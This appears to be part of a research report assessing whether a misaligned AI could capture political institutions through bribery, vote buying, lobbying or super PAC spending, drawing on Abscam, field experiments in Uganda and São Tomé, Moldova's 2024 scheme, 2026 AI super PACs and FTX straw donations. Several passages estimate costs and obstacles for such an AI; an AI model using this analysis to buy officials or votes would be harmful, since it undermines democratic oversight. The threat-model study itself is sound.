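### From one member to a majority

Nearly everything for sale in these cases was something a member could provide alone: a speech, a written question, a letter, an introduction, a private bill or the release of an arms sale. None of the payments is known to have changed the result of a vote. The closest comparison is still Peru, where Montesinos bribed twelve members because he was ten short of a majority.

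The money would hardly be an obstacle. Ten members at Abscam's $50,000 each would cost about $2.3 million today. But the buyer would also have to get ten acceptances before anybody reported him. Suppose he had Abscam's middlemen and therefore its acceptance rate of seven in nine, and that one in nine would report the offer, as EBSCO says Pressler did. The formula from the sceptics' case then gives him at most

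(7 ÷ (7 + 1))¹⁰ ≈ 26 percent.

A buyer who needed one member would have up to an 88 percent chance. These figures are very rough and come from nine hand-picked people, but the gap between one member and ten would remain even if the rates were somewhat different.

A legislator also has to be able to explain an unusual vote. Even for a private bill, Lederer worried that people would ask why a Philadelphia congressman had suddenly taken an interest in a foreigner, so he suggested that the sheikh acquire a legitimate interest in the city's port. Recorded votes let a buyer confirm that the legislator voted as agreed, but party leaders and reporters can see them too. Gill's speeches attracted little attention because his party colleagues were willing to say much the same things.

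Blocking a decision can be much easier than getting one. A law needs a majority in each house of Congress and usually the president's signature, while a single chairman can sometimes delay a bill or a sale for months. A misaligned AI that wanted to delay a law against it might therefore need only one well-placed member. The prices here are most relevant to that case, although a majority determined to pass the law could often get around that member. Institutional capture would require members who kept doing what the payer wanted on one issue after another, and none of these cases comes close to that.

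The fictional sheikhs' success in recruiting congressmen suggests that an AI might be able to do the same, but it would also need the kind of support they had. Time magazine put the cost of the whole operation, which also pursued other crimes, at about $800,000, while six payments of up to $50,000 each come to at most $300,000. About 100 agents took part, and some sat in hotel rooms and handed over the cash in person. They also didn't have to avoid detection by the FBI. Even so, by the end of 1979 the sheikhs were losing credibility because the large investments they had promised never appeared, and each new middleman was another person who could expose them.

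## The price of a vote and what it buys

Unlike members of Congress, ordinary citizens vote by secret ballot, so a buyer has to trust them to keep their word. *Vote buying*, giving a voter money or goods in exchange for a vote, is still common in many countries. Prices are low, but researchers disagree about how often vote buying changes who wins.

### What a vote costs

In São Tomé and Príncipe, a small island country off West Africa, politicians began buying many more votes after the discovery of offshore oil. The economist Pedro Vicente surveyed voters there about two elections in 2006. In *Is Vote Buying Effective?* (2007), he reports a median price of $7.10 for a vote in the parliamentary election and $4.20 in the presidential one. Average income was about $100 a month, so a vote cost about two days' income in the first and a little over one day's in the second. That average includes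 children, so the price was probably fewer days' pay for a working adult.

*Eat Widely, Vote Wisely* (Blattman, Larreguy and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier estimate that the price of a vote in Uganda was five days' average income in 2011. The paper's own survey after the 2016 election suggests much smaller sums. In villages where its experiment did not intervene, 28 percent of people said they had received cash from an incumbent, and the average amount was 1,055 shillings. If that average includes people who received nothing, recipients got an average of about 3,800 shillings, or little more than $1. Some also got soap, sugar or salt.

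Votes cost more for more important offices. *Temptation in Vote-Selling* (Hicken, Leider and colleagues, 2017) reports that in Sorsogon City in the Philippines, candidates for mayor and vice-mayor in 2013 typically paid 250 to 500 pesos (about $6 to $12) a vote, while candidates for the city council paid 20 to 100 pesos (about $0.50 to $2.40). Votes also seem to cost more in richer countries. DW reports that people in Moldova received about €100 ($108) for a vote in 2024.

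### What the buyer cannot see

São Tomé and Príncipe had roughly 100,000 voters in 2006. Paying each of them $4.20 would have cost less than the $500,000 that Montesinos paid Peru's Channel 2 every month. If each payment had reliably bought a vote, almost any rich person could have chosen the president.

But one voter there said, "Anyway, I can vote for whoever I want." People accepted about 90 percent of the offers Vicente heard about. Only 14 percent of those who knew of an offer also knew of any attempt to enforce the bargain, for example by demanding a photograph of the ballot paper. Nearly 90 percent of those who had seen vote buying in their neighbourhood said both candidates were doing it. Many voters could therefore take money from both sides and vote as they liked.

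Democratic Audit's *Do election handouts actually ‘buy’ votes?* (2018) gives the secret ballot as the first of three reasons why handouts are unlikely to sway elections. Secrecy seems to matter a lot. In a model by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which Vicente and Wantchekon (2009) summarise in *Clientelism and vote buying*, someone who can see how committee members vote may be able to sway them at no cost.

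Suppose each of eleven members would lose $1,000 if a proposal passed. The buyer promises each of them $1,001 for a yes vote that proves decisive and $1 for one that does not. Each member then does $1 better by voting yes, whether or not the vote is decisive. All eleven vote yes, so nobody's vote is decisive and the buyer pays $11. This works only if the members believe the promise and keep quiet about it, and if the buyer knows who voted yes, which a secret ballot prevents.

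### Why buyers pay anyway

Some voters feel they should return a favour. People in Ugandan focus groups said that money "softens people's hearts". Blattman and colleagues build this into a model. Leaving out ordinary campaigning, the incumbent's expected share of the vote is

½ + ρ(βb₁ − b₂),

where *b₁* and *b₂* are the amounts of vote buying by the incumbent and the challenger, *ρ* is the strength of voters' wish to return a favour, and *β* is the incumbent's advantage, which is greater than 1. If *ρ* is zero, no amount of money changes the result. If both candidates buy, their efforts partly cancel out.

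The political scientist Susan Stokes and her colleagues emphasise brokers, local people who hand out the money and know their neighbours well enough to guess who will keep the bargain. In Uganda, 73 percent of the 438 brokers whom Blattman and colleagues surveyed were confident that people who took gifts voted as agreed. They may have overstated their confidence, since they are paid to deliver votes. But 28 percent said they had cast ballots for recipients who pretended to be illiterate, which gave them better grounds for confidence. Incumbents also supervise brokers through several layers of managers, who compare election results across the brokers' areas. The price of a vote doesn't include the cost of this organisation.

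Another political scientist, Simeon Nichter, argues that much apparent vote buying is really *turnout buying*, which means paying people who already support a candidate to go and vote. The buyer doesn't need to see the ballot, only whether the supporter turns up. The evidence is mixed. *Do gifts buy votes?* (2021) finds that gifts were associated with higher turnout in only 6 of 17 African elections. *The Machine Works* argues that such weak results come from surveys that lump turnout buying together with other payments, and that turnout buying is very effective when measured separately. It also notes that door-to-door canvassing, which is legal, raises turnout by more than 6 percentage points on average without paying voters.

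Eric Kramon, who has studied elections in Kenya, treats a gift as a signal. Handing out money shows that a candidate has money, and voters may conclude that he can win and will look after them in office. Gifts could then influence people who never receive one, and nobody has to make sure that recipients vote as agreed. This only works if voters know who the gifts are from. In Sorsogon City, campaigns stapled the candidate's flyer to packets of food.

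A candidate can also promise a reward, such as a public job, that depends on his winning. The voter then has a reason to vote for him even though the ballot is secret, which makes the deal easier to enforce than one paid in cash beforehand. Vicente and Wantchekon find that such promises work particularly well for incumbents, who already control public jobs. An outside payer would need a candidate whose promises voters believed.

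### Experiments on vote selling

Researchers have tried to weaken vote buying in randomly chosen places, or among randomly chosen people, and measured what changed, because they can hardly hand out bribes at random.

In the Philippine experiment, Hicken and colleagues asked 883 registered voters in Sorsogon City to rate the candidates before the 2013 election. They invited a random third of the voters to promise not to take money, and another random third to promise to vote according to conscience even if they took it. The rest made no promise. After the election, the researchers asked everyone how they had voted. They counted people as vote-switchers if they had voted for a candidate who was not among their favourites in the first survey. People switch for many reasons, but the promises should affect only the switching that money causes.

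In the council election, 47.1 percent of the people who made no promise switched. Inviting people to promise to refuse money cut switching by 10.9 percentage points, although only 51 percent of those invited made the promise. This is good evidence that even payments of a dollar or two change some votes. It relies on people's own reports of how they voted. But if they had lied to look consistent, they would presumably have lied at least as much about the race for mayor, where the invitation had almost no effect.

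The researchers think the larger payments for mayor were too tempting for a promise to overcome. Alternatively, those payments may not have been changing many votes. The promise to take the money but vote according to conscience worked less well than the promise to refuse it, perhaps because people overestimated how well they could ignore a gift.

The experiments in São Tomé and Uganda could also measure effects on election results. In São Tomé, Vicente randomly selected 40 of 50 census areas for a campaign against vote buying before the 2006 presidential election. His team distributed 10,000 leaflets on behalf of the National Electoral Commission and told people that accepting a gift mattered less than letting it influence their vote. The team interviewed the same 1,034 people before and after the election.

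The campaign made people less likely to think that money was deciding votes in their area. Green's *Brief 20*, which summarises the later results, reports that the campaign lowered turnout by 3 to 6 percentage points, raised support for the incumbent by nearly 4 points, and lowered support for the challenger by nearly as much. So vote buying had apparently been raising turnout and helping the challenger. In the 2007 draft, however, the effect on turnout was not statistically significant.

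The Ugandan study was much larger. Before the 2016 election, activists held meetings, put up posters and distributed leaflets in more than 1,400 villages. The researchers randomly chose two-thirds of 918 parishes to have at least one polling station included in the campaign, and later surveyed 28,454 people. Only a third of the resolutions that villages adopted committed them to stop selling votes, while the rest advised people to "eat widely, but vote wisely", meaning take the gifts and vote for whomever they preferred.

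Incumbents bought as many votes as before, and challengers bought more because they now saw a chance in places that incumbents had dominated. In parishes where the campaign covered every polling station, the president lost 3.2 percentage points of the vote and incumbent members of parliament lost 4.2. The president's loss had disappeared by the 2021 election. Blattman and colleagues do not think changes in voters' attitudes alone can explain the 2016 swing, so part of it probably came from the challengers' extra campaigning and gifts.

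The campaigns helped opposite sides in the two countries, each by about 3 to 4 percentage points. Neither came close to changing who became president, because the incumbent won by 60.6 percent to 38.8 in São Tomé and by 60.8 to 35.4 in Uganda. These experiments don't measure the full effect of vote buying, because neither campaign stopped it, but they suggest that vote buying matters mainly in close elections.

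Buyers may have more success in small towns, since a few hundred extra voters can decide a local election but would hardly matter in a national one. *Voter Buying* (2016) examines Brazilian towns where politicians rewarded outsiders for registering to vote locally. Audits of the voter rolls reduced the electorate by 12 percentage points and mayors' chances of re-election by 18 points.

### Moldova, 2024 and 2025

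On 20 October 2024, Moldovans voted in the first round of a presidential election and in a referendum on joining the European Union. Moldovan police say that Ilan Shor, a fugitive pro-Russian businessman, ran a scheme to buy votes in both. They said on 3 October that $15 million had arrived from Russia in September, according to The Moscow Times (2024). Three weeks later they reported another $24 million for October (Dysa, 2024, *Moldova police say businessman Shor channelled $24 million to pay off voters*). Shor denies wrongdoing, and the Kremlin denies interfering.

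Police traced the $39 million to the bank accounts of about 138,000 people, roughly 5 percent of the population, and RFE/RL reports that police believe the true number of recipients was higher. This comes to about $283 per known recipient, which is more than DW's $108 a vote partly because the money also paid for the votes of recipients' relatives. President Maia Sandu claimed that criminal groups had tried to buy up to 300,000 votes, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia-based oligarch funneled $39 million into vote-buying scheme in Moldova*. For 300,000 votes, $39 million would be $130 a vote, much closer to DW's figure.

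Moldovan ministers have given much higher totals. One deputy prime minister put all Russian interference in the two votes, including disinformation, at almost €100 million (Babel, *In October the Russian Federation transferred more than 24 million to Moldova*). In April 2025 the prime minister said that Russia had spent nearly €200 million (about $220 million) on buying votes alone (The Kyiv Independent, *Russia spends nearly $220 million to rig Moldova's election, EU referendum*). That would be about $1,600 per known recipient. The following estimate uses the police figure because it is tied to particular accounts, but that figure is probably too low, since it covers only two months of bank transfers and leaves out cash.

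The buyer needs to know the cost of a vote that the money changed, which is

M ÷ [(1 − t) × N × (1 − s) × c].

Here *M* is the money that reached recipients, *N* is the number of recipients, and *t* is the share of the original budget that brokers stole. *s* is the share of recipients who would have voted as the buyer wanted anyway, and *c* is the share of the other recipients whose votes the money changed. The true values of *t*, *s* and *c* are unknown. The table assumes that *c* is either one half or one in ten, then also assumes that *s* is one half and *t* is one quarter.

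| | Money changed half of the other recipients' votes | Money changed one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| No existing supporters, no theft | $565 | $2,830 |
| Half were existing supporters | $1,130 | $5,650 |
| Brokers also stole a quarter | $1,510 | $7,540 |

The assumption about supporters has some basis. Police said the network had recruited 70,000 "sympathizers", about half of the 138,000, although the word may not mean that they were supporters before the money arrived. Theft may have taken less than a quarter of the money, because much of it went straight to recipients' accounts. Even without theft, a changed vote costs at least ten times the $108 that a voter reportedly received.

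The buyer lost, but only narrowly in the referendum. The official count was 50.35 percent for the EU and 49.65 percent against, a margin of about 10,600 votes. Each voter who switches sides moves the margin by two, so about 5,300 more switches would have reversed the result. At the prices in the table's last row, those switches would have cost another $8 million to $40 million. The true cost might have been higher, since the network had presumably recruited the most willing people first.

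The presidency would have cost far more. Sandu won the second round in November by about 180,000 votes, so reversing the result would have required about 90,000 voters to switch sides, at a cost of about $136 million to $680 million at the same prices. Her party also kept its majority in parliament in September 2025. A buyer who could have won the referendum would still have faced a hostile president and government. Even a winning candidate doesn't have to obey whoever paid for his votes, and he must face the voters again a few years later.

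The scheme involved too many people to stay secret, but the payments continued after it was exposed. Police described it publicly at the start of October, yet that month's transfers were larger than September's. By 24 October police had fined about 500 people, fewer than one in 250 of the known recipients. They could not arrest Shor, and the transfers came from a Russian state bank that was already under Western sanctions. A misaligned AI could probably afford $108 a voter, but it would also need a candidate or cause to support and a way to keep paying after the police had found the accounts.

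## Campaign spending and lobbying

The payments to Moldovan voters were illegal, but a donor in the United States can lawfully spend any amount on advertisements that tell people how to vote. Donors usually do this through a *super PAC*, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. Companies can also pay lobbyists to try to influence Congress and federal agencies. An AI that controlled a company might do both, so it matters whether lawful spending can capture an institution.

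### Why there is so little money in politics

In *The Purchase of Politicians* (1972), the economist Gordon Tullock asked why so little is spent on politics, a question now called the Tullock puzzle. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, estimated that the 2024 federal elections cost nearly $16 billion, and its figures for federal lobbying in 2023 and 2024 add up to almost $9 billion. Together, these come to about 0.2 percent of the roughly $12.9 trillion the federal government spent over those two years. If donations bought policy at these prices, companies should keep giving until the last dollar earned no more than it would in any other investment.

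Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder argue in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003) that giving to a campaign is mostly a form of consumption, like giving to a charity, rather than an investment. This is the best-known answer to the question in their title. Most of the money came from individuals, typically in sums of around $100, which is too little for a donor to expect a law in return. People also gave more as their incomes rose.

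Companies gave surprisingly little to candidates. A company's political committee could give a candidate $10,000 over an election cycle, but the average donation was about $1,700. Only about 4 percent of donations were at or near the limit, so the limit doesn't explain why companies gave so little. Ansolabehere and his colleagues reviewed about 40 studies of whether donations change how members of Congress vote. In roughly three out of four, donations had no statistically significant effect or seemed to move votes away from what the donor wanted.

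Part of this answer is now out of date. Super PACs did not exist until 2010, and some donors now give sums that are hard to compare with a gift to charity. But the total is still tiny compared with the budget, so the puzzle remains.

Critics have four main replies. One is that donations are the wrong thing to count, because interest groups spend many times more on lobbying than their committees give to candidates. They do spend more on lobbying, but the 0.2 percent figure already includes it.

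Another possible explanation is that recorded votes are the wrong place to look for the influence of donations. Congress votes on a bill only after somebody has decided what it says and whether it gets a vote. *Buying Time* (Hall and Wayman, 1990), a study of three House committees, found that donations were linked to how hard members worked on a bill behind the scenes, mainly among members who already agreed with the donor.

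The third reply is that money can influence politicians without being spent. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan 2013) models a group that threatens to fund a politician's opponent unless she does what it wants. If she gives in, the group keeps its money. A group with $10 million could threaten fifty members at once, provided that few of them refused, and the records would show almost no spending even though the members had done what the group wanted. This solution to the puzzle is clever but very hard to test, because the records would look the same if the members had simply agreed with the group.

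Finally, money may work well on provisions so narrow that hardly anyone else notices them. De Figueiredo and Silverman (2006), in *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying*, looked at grants that Congress set aside for particular universities. Universities with a local member on one of the committees that write spending bills gained between $11 and $36 for each dollar they spent on lobbying. Those without one gained little or nothing. Lobbying seems to have worked by helping a friendly legislator do a favour.

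### Whether spending wins elections

A threat to fund an opponent frightens a politician only if the money could make her lose her seat. Candidates who spend more win more often, but this is weak evidence that spending wins elections, because donors prefer to give to likely winners.

The economist Steven Levitt found a way round this in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (1994). He took elections to the US House between 1972 and 1990 in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. If a candidate is charming, or the district leans her way, that is roughly as true in the second race as in the first. So he compared the change in her spending with the change in her share of the vote:

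change in vote share = β × change in spending + other changes,

where β is the effect of a dollar. An extra $100,000 in 1990 dollars (about $260,000 today) gained a candidate a third of a percentage point at most. One point would therefore cost at least $780,000 or so in today's money.

This method would understate the effect of spending if candidates raise more money when they expect a harder fight. Levitt's price of $780,000 a point also can't be extrapolated to the sums that super PACs now spend. At that price, $8 million would move a House race by about ten points, but the first advertisements introduce a candidate and later ones mostly repeat what voters have already heard, so the price of each additional point presumably rises a good deal.

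Experiments suggest that the effect may be smaller still. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 49 field experiments, including nine of their own, in which campaigns contacted some randomly chosen voters but not others. Their best estimate of the effect of contact on whom people voted for in a general election was zero. Most of the experiments tested visits, phone calls and letters, so they provide less evidence about television advertising.

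Campaigns did sometimes change minds months before election day, but the effect had faded by the time people voted. They were also more effective in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where voters can't just follow the party label. Someone trying to choose a member of Congress would therefore probably have more influence by spending the money in a primary than in the general election.

### What donors and lobbyists get

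Money is better at getting meetings with legislators and their senior staff. In an experiment published in 2016, Kalla and Broockman worked with a liberal campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members about a bill. All the attendees had donated to campaigns, but the group told only some of the offices, chosen at random, about the donations. It told the rest only that the attendees were constituents. Of the offices that knew about the donations, 12.5 percent arranged a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4 percent of the others.

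Those percentages are based on only about a dozen meetings, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The experiment also did not measure whether anybody changed a vote. But it is good evidence that donors get access, because the two groups of offices received almost the same request.

Lobbyists sell access too. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) found in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office. Their knowledge of policy had not changed, so clients had apparently been paying for the connection. An AI could write briefings and draft amendments for almost nothing, but it would have to hire lobbyists with connections to get them read by the right person.

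### A return of 22,000 percent

The most quoted figure on lobbying, a return of 22,000 percent, comes from a tax holiday. In 2004 Congress let American companies bring home foreign profits for a limited time at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of up to 35 percent. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) identified 93 companies that had lobbied for this. They had spent $282.7 million on lobbying and saved $62.5 billion in tax, or more than $220 for every dollar spent.

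*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang 2016) seems to contradict this. Kang collected data on the energy bills before Congress in 2007 and 2008 and the energy industry's lobbying on them, then fitted a model in which companies for and against each policy decide how much to spend. Lobbying had a very small effect on a policy's chance of becoming law, but the average return was still over 130 percent.

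The two results are compatible. What a company can expect to gain from lobbying is

Δp × V − c,

where Δp is the change in the chance that the law passes, V is what the law is worth to the company, and c is the cost of lobbying. Suppose a law would be worth $1 billion to a company, which spends $1 million and raises the chance of passage from 10 percent to 10.23 percent. The expected benefit is 0.0023 × $1 billion, or $2.3 million. After subtracting the cost, the company is $1.3 million ahead, a return of 130 percent. Nine times out of ten the law fails anyway and the money is gone. If it passes, somebody will divide $1 billion by $1 million and report that the company made a thousand dollars for each dollar it spent.

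The figure of 22,000 percent comes from this second kind of sum. It is the true return only if the tax holiday had no chance without the lobbying and was certain with it. To break even, the 93 companies needed to raise the chance of passage by just

$282.7 million ÷ $62.5 billion ≈ 0.45 percentage points.

If they raised it by one point, their return was about 120 percent, close to Kang's average. Nobody knows how much they actually raised it. About 840 companies used the holiday, hundreds of them not among the 93. This suggests another answer to the Tullock puzzle, which is that companies spend little because they hope others will pay for a law that benefits them all.

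So a high return does not mean that the buyer gets what it pays for. An oil company can make many small bets over decades and profit on average. But if a misaligned AI needed one particular law, raising the chance of getting it from 10 percent to 10.23 percent would be almost no help.

Stopping a law is easier than passing one. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 issues being lobbied in Washington and found that policy on most of them had not changed two years later. The side with more money won at most slightly more often.

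### Musk in Wisconsin and crypto in Ohio

Wisconsin's supreme court election in April 2025 decided whether liberals would keep their majority on the court. Elon Musk and groups he funded spent more than $20 million to help the conservative candidate, Brad Schimel. Musk also came close to buying votes by offering $100 to voters who signed a petition against "activist judges" and giving $1 million each to two voters at a rally. The state's attorney general sued to stop the $1 million payments, but the courts let them go ahead.

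Schimel lost by ten points. His opponent, Susan Crawford, also had rich backers, and the two sides together spent about $100 million, a record for an American judicial election. Musk's money may have gained Schimel some votes, but Musk's involvement gave Democrats someone to campaign against.

The cryptocurrency industry had done much better a few months earlier. Its super PAC, Fairshake, and affiliated groups spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections, and about nine in ten of the candidates they supported won. Fairshake spent the most, about $40 million, to defeat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry who chaired the Senate's banking committee. Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Donald Trump carried by eleven. Marketplace's *The rise of the pro-AI PAC* (2025) credits the industry's spending with helping to make Congress and the Trump administration friendlier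 to crypto.

In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which gave the industry the rules it wanted for stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of the dollar. This may be the best recent evidence that campaign money can buy a law, although Brown's defeat did not decide the result. The Senate passed the bill by 68 votes to 30, and Republicans would have held the majority, and therefore the banking committee, even if he had won. If the $40 million mattered, it was probably because it scared the 18 Democrats who voted for the bill, but they may also have thought the bill was reasonable. Trump already supported it without persuasion from Fairshake.

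The crypto industry's influence over elections has not lasted well. The crypto super PAC Fairshake spent $166 million in 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler write in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that it "spent big and lost even bigger". Brown won a Senate seat again that November.

### The AI industry in the 2026 elections

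AI companies and their investors copied Fairshake. Leading the Future supports light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which gets much of its money from the AI company Anthropic and people connected to it, supports stronger safeguards. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First over $63 million. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) gives a lower total of $79 million, but it covers only House and Senate seats.

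Their biggest fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, which covers much of Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires large AI companies to report on their safeguards against catastrophes. Leading the Future made him its first target. He was not close to being the frontrunner, and the attack helped his campaign, as Weigel (2025) observed in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. Seven months later, the many advertisements had still mainly made him better known, according to WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

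He lost to Micah Lasher by 35 percent to 39. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, but super PACs linked to Anthropic and one funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen spent about $18 million in his favour, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) reports that the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on Lasher. Each side therefore had roughly $18 million, so the money may largely have cancelled out, as it does when both candidates buy votes. Lasher also had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman.

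Even if the $8 million did decide the race, it bought little. Leading the Future had paid to keep out a supporter of regulation, but Lasher supported it too. Both had campaigned on AI safety, and on the night he won, Lasher said he would not be "taking my cues" from either company on protecting children.

The spending may have been meant to frighten other legislators. Bores warned during the campaign that it would deter them from regulating AI, according to AP's *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026). If it did, there would be no record of the bills they never introduced. But two legislators behind other major state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in Congress in November with Public First's help. Leading the Future also lost some of its donors over the fight. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million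 after OpenAI's employees objected, and the venture capitalist Ron Conway said he would not give again.

Both networks became more cautious after the primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that they had put $50.7 million into primaries, but that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Sataua lists what they spent in some of the most competitive races.

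| Race | Candidate backed | Backer | Spent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (Republican) | Leading the Future's Republican arm and Building the Future | $4.8 million | lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana's 1st district | Aaron Flint (Republican) | Leading the Future | $590,000 | conceded, trailing 45.7% to 51.5% |
| Florida's 25th district | Scott Singer (Republican) | Public First | $857,000 | lost, 46.4% to 51.5% |
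| Florida's 25th district | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Leading the Future | $260,000 | won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Public First | $274,000 | won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

These results don't measure the effect of the money, because Democrats did well across the country that night. The South Carolina result is still striking, since Trump had won the state by 18 points two years earlier. Graham's opponent attacked her for the industry's support, calling her "Data Center Darline". Super PACs have to report their donors, but some of those donors are nonprofits that don't have to disclose where their own money came from. A candidate whose backer turned out to be a misaligned AI would probably face harsher attacks than Graham did.

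Larger budgets did not help much either. Musk spent more than $445 million on the 2026 elections, about eight times as much as Leading the Future. Roughly $224 million of it went to Republicans in Texas, according to Miller and colleagues, but Democrats won nearly every statewide race there. The rich fared better in California, where a proposed wealth tax was trailing, according to *"This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics"* (Gioino, 2026).

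### Why the success rates look so good

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 of them (85 percent) had won when NDTV Profit counted, with two races not yet called. Only 10 of Public First's 17 candidates won (59 percent). This difference doesn't mean that Leading the Future's money worked better, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won without it.

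White's *Election results* tracked $133.8 million that crypto and AI super PACs had spent in the primaries for 88 seats. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91 percent, but only 72 percent of the money was spent on the winning side, because they spent the most where they were least sure of winning.

Spending on safe seats makes sense for a donor who wants access, since the winner will be in office for years and may remember who helped. But the donor can't force the winner to do anything in return. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and supported state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the candidates it helped most, called for "federal guardrails". Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that OpenAI's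 chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

It may be working better than he thinks if the aim is to prevent a law. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, so 41 senators can block one. Some of the 41 would oppose regulation anyway, so a donor would need to win over only the rest. That might well cost less than Leading the Future spent. But the donor would have to keep them on its side year after year, while the public turned against it. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought that AI would do society more harm than good, and a senator who needs their votes may fear them more than he fears a super PAC.

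## FTX: political donations from stolen customer money

Unlike Elon Musk, Sam Bankman-Fried made political donations with his customers' money, much of it under other people's names. In 2019 he founded FTX, a website for buying and selling cryptocurrencies that became the second-largest in the world. He also controlled a hedge fund, Alameda Research, which spent billions of dollars that FTX's customers had deposited and thought they could withdraw. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. By then some of the money had gone to politicians in both parties, so the case is rare evidence of whether stolen money can enter American politics unnoticed and what it can buy before it is discovered.

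### How much, and in whose names

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York puts the donations at more than $100 million (about $115 million today) in *The Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2024). It believes this was the largest campaign finance offence ever. FTX's bankruptcy lawyers put the total at $93 million, according to Fortune (2023).

Roll Call found in federal filings that Bankman-Fried reported $39.9 million in donations under his own name in 2021 and 2022. If these totals cover the same donations, roughly $60 million went out under other names or without disclosure. Prosecutors say more than 300 contributions, worth tens of millions of dollars, were illegal because they came from straw donors or company funds.

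Two executives donated Alameda's money in their own names. Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, gave to the left, and Ryan Salame, who ran its Bahamian subsidiary, gave to Republicans. Alameda recorded the transfers as loans or expenses. Salame admitted to $10 million of contributions falsely labelled as loans, according to Blockworks' *Former FTX exec Ryan Salame pleads guilty weeks before Bankman-Fried's trial*. A political consultant told one executive, apparently Singh, that he would be "the center left face of our spending". The Los Angeles Times' *Sam Bankman-Fried prosecutors allege plot to shape crypto policy* (2023) connects this message to $1.1 million that Singh gave to a committee supporting LGBTQ candidates in July 2022.

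The false names misled election regulators about where the money came from and kept each party from learning how much Bankman-Fried gave to the other. Salame told a confidant that Republicans won't speak to someone who donates to a Democrat, and that Democrats are just as bad. Bankman-Fried was publicly a Democratic donor but, according to the indictment, which Law&Crime quotes, he preferred to keep his Republican donations "dark".

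After FTX collapsed, Sam Bankman-Fried claimed to have given Republicans about as much as Democrats. In *Campaign finance complaint filed against Sam Bankman-Fried*, the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) inferred from this claim that he had made at least $37 million in hidden donations. That figure depends on his word, and his trial judge said he had repeatedly committed perjury.

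It is also unclear how much of the $100 million belonged to customers. The prosecutors' memorandum on Bankman-Fried says all of it came from Alameda "and ultimately customers". The same office's *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* on Salame (2024) says only that customers had lost at least some of it. Alameda mixed customers' deposits with other money, so the Salame memorandum's wording is probably safer.

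### What regulators noticed

Bankman-Fried began giving large sums around 2020. The donations through Singh and Salame ran from the autumn of 2021 until the November 2022 midterm elections.

The donations ended when FTX collapsed, for reasons unrelated to politics. On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published Alameda's leaked balance sheet, and customers started to withdraw their money. They took out $5 billion on the following Sunday alone, according to Fortune (2022). On Tuesday 8 November, election day, Bankman-Fried's fortune fell from $15.6 billion to perhaps less than $1 billion. FTX filed for bankruptcy three days later.

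There is no sign that the Federal Election Commission, which enforces federal donation rules, had noticed anything by then, though this isn't conclusive because it keeps open cases confidential. But in December CREW was still asking it to start an investigation, in a *Complaint* (2022) that relied on what Bankman-Fried had just admitted in an interview.

One false name came to light before the collapse, in Oregon. On 4 October 2022 the state's Democratic Party received $500,000, the largest donation in its history, and reported that it came from Prime Trust, a financial technology company in Nevada. The Oregonian newspaper asked about the donation, and weeks later the party's director admitted that the donor was Singh, according to The Chronicle. Umbrella Report (2024) recounts that Singh learned of the party's mistake from an FTX group chat on the last Friday of October. Oregon's secretary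 of state opened an investigation in November because of the newspaper's story, according to OPB (2022).

The reporters had attributed the money to Singh rather than Prime Trust, but it was not really his either. After FTX collapsed, he admitted under oath that Bankman-Fried's companies had paid for donations in his name.

Some of the party's staff may have known more than the reporters did. *DEMS KNEW, COVERED UP, $500K FTX DONATION NOT FROM BANK*, published by Oregon Roundup, a newsletter hostile to the party, draws on state investigators' records. It reports that some staff had expected the money to come from Bankman-Fried or a super PAC connected to him, and knew that the super PAC had misreported an earlier donation in the same way. One of them wrote, "I will keep my mouth shut for sure." People who benefit from a secret payment have an obvious reason not to report it, although the sceptics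 expect people who learn of one to do so.

The state first proposed to fine the party $35,000, then settled for $15,000, or 3 percent of the donation. In 2024 the Oregon Department of Justice announced in *Singh-DPO Donation Investigation Finds Insufficient Evidence to Support Criminal Charges* that it could not prove that Singh or anyone else had committed a crime under state law.

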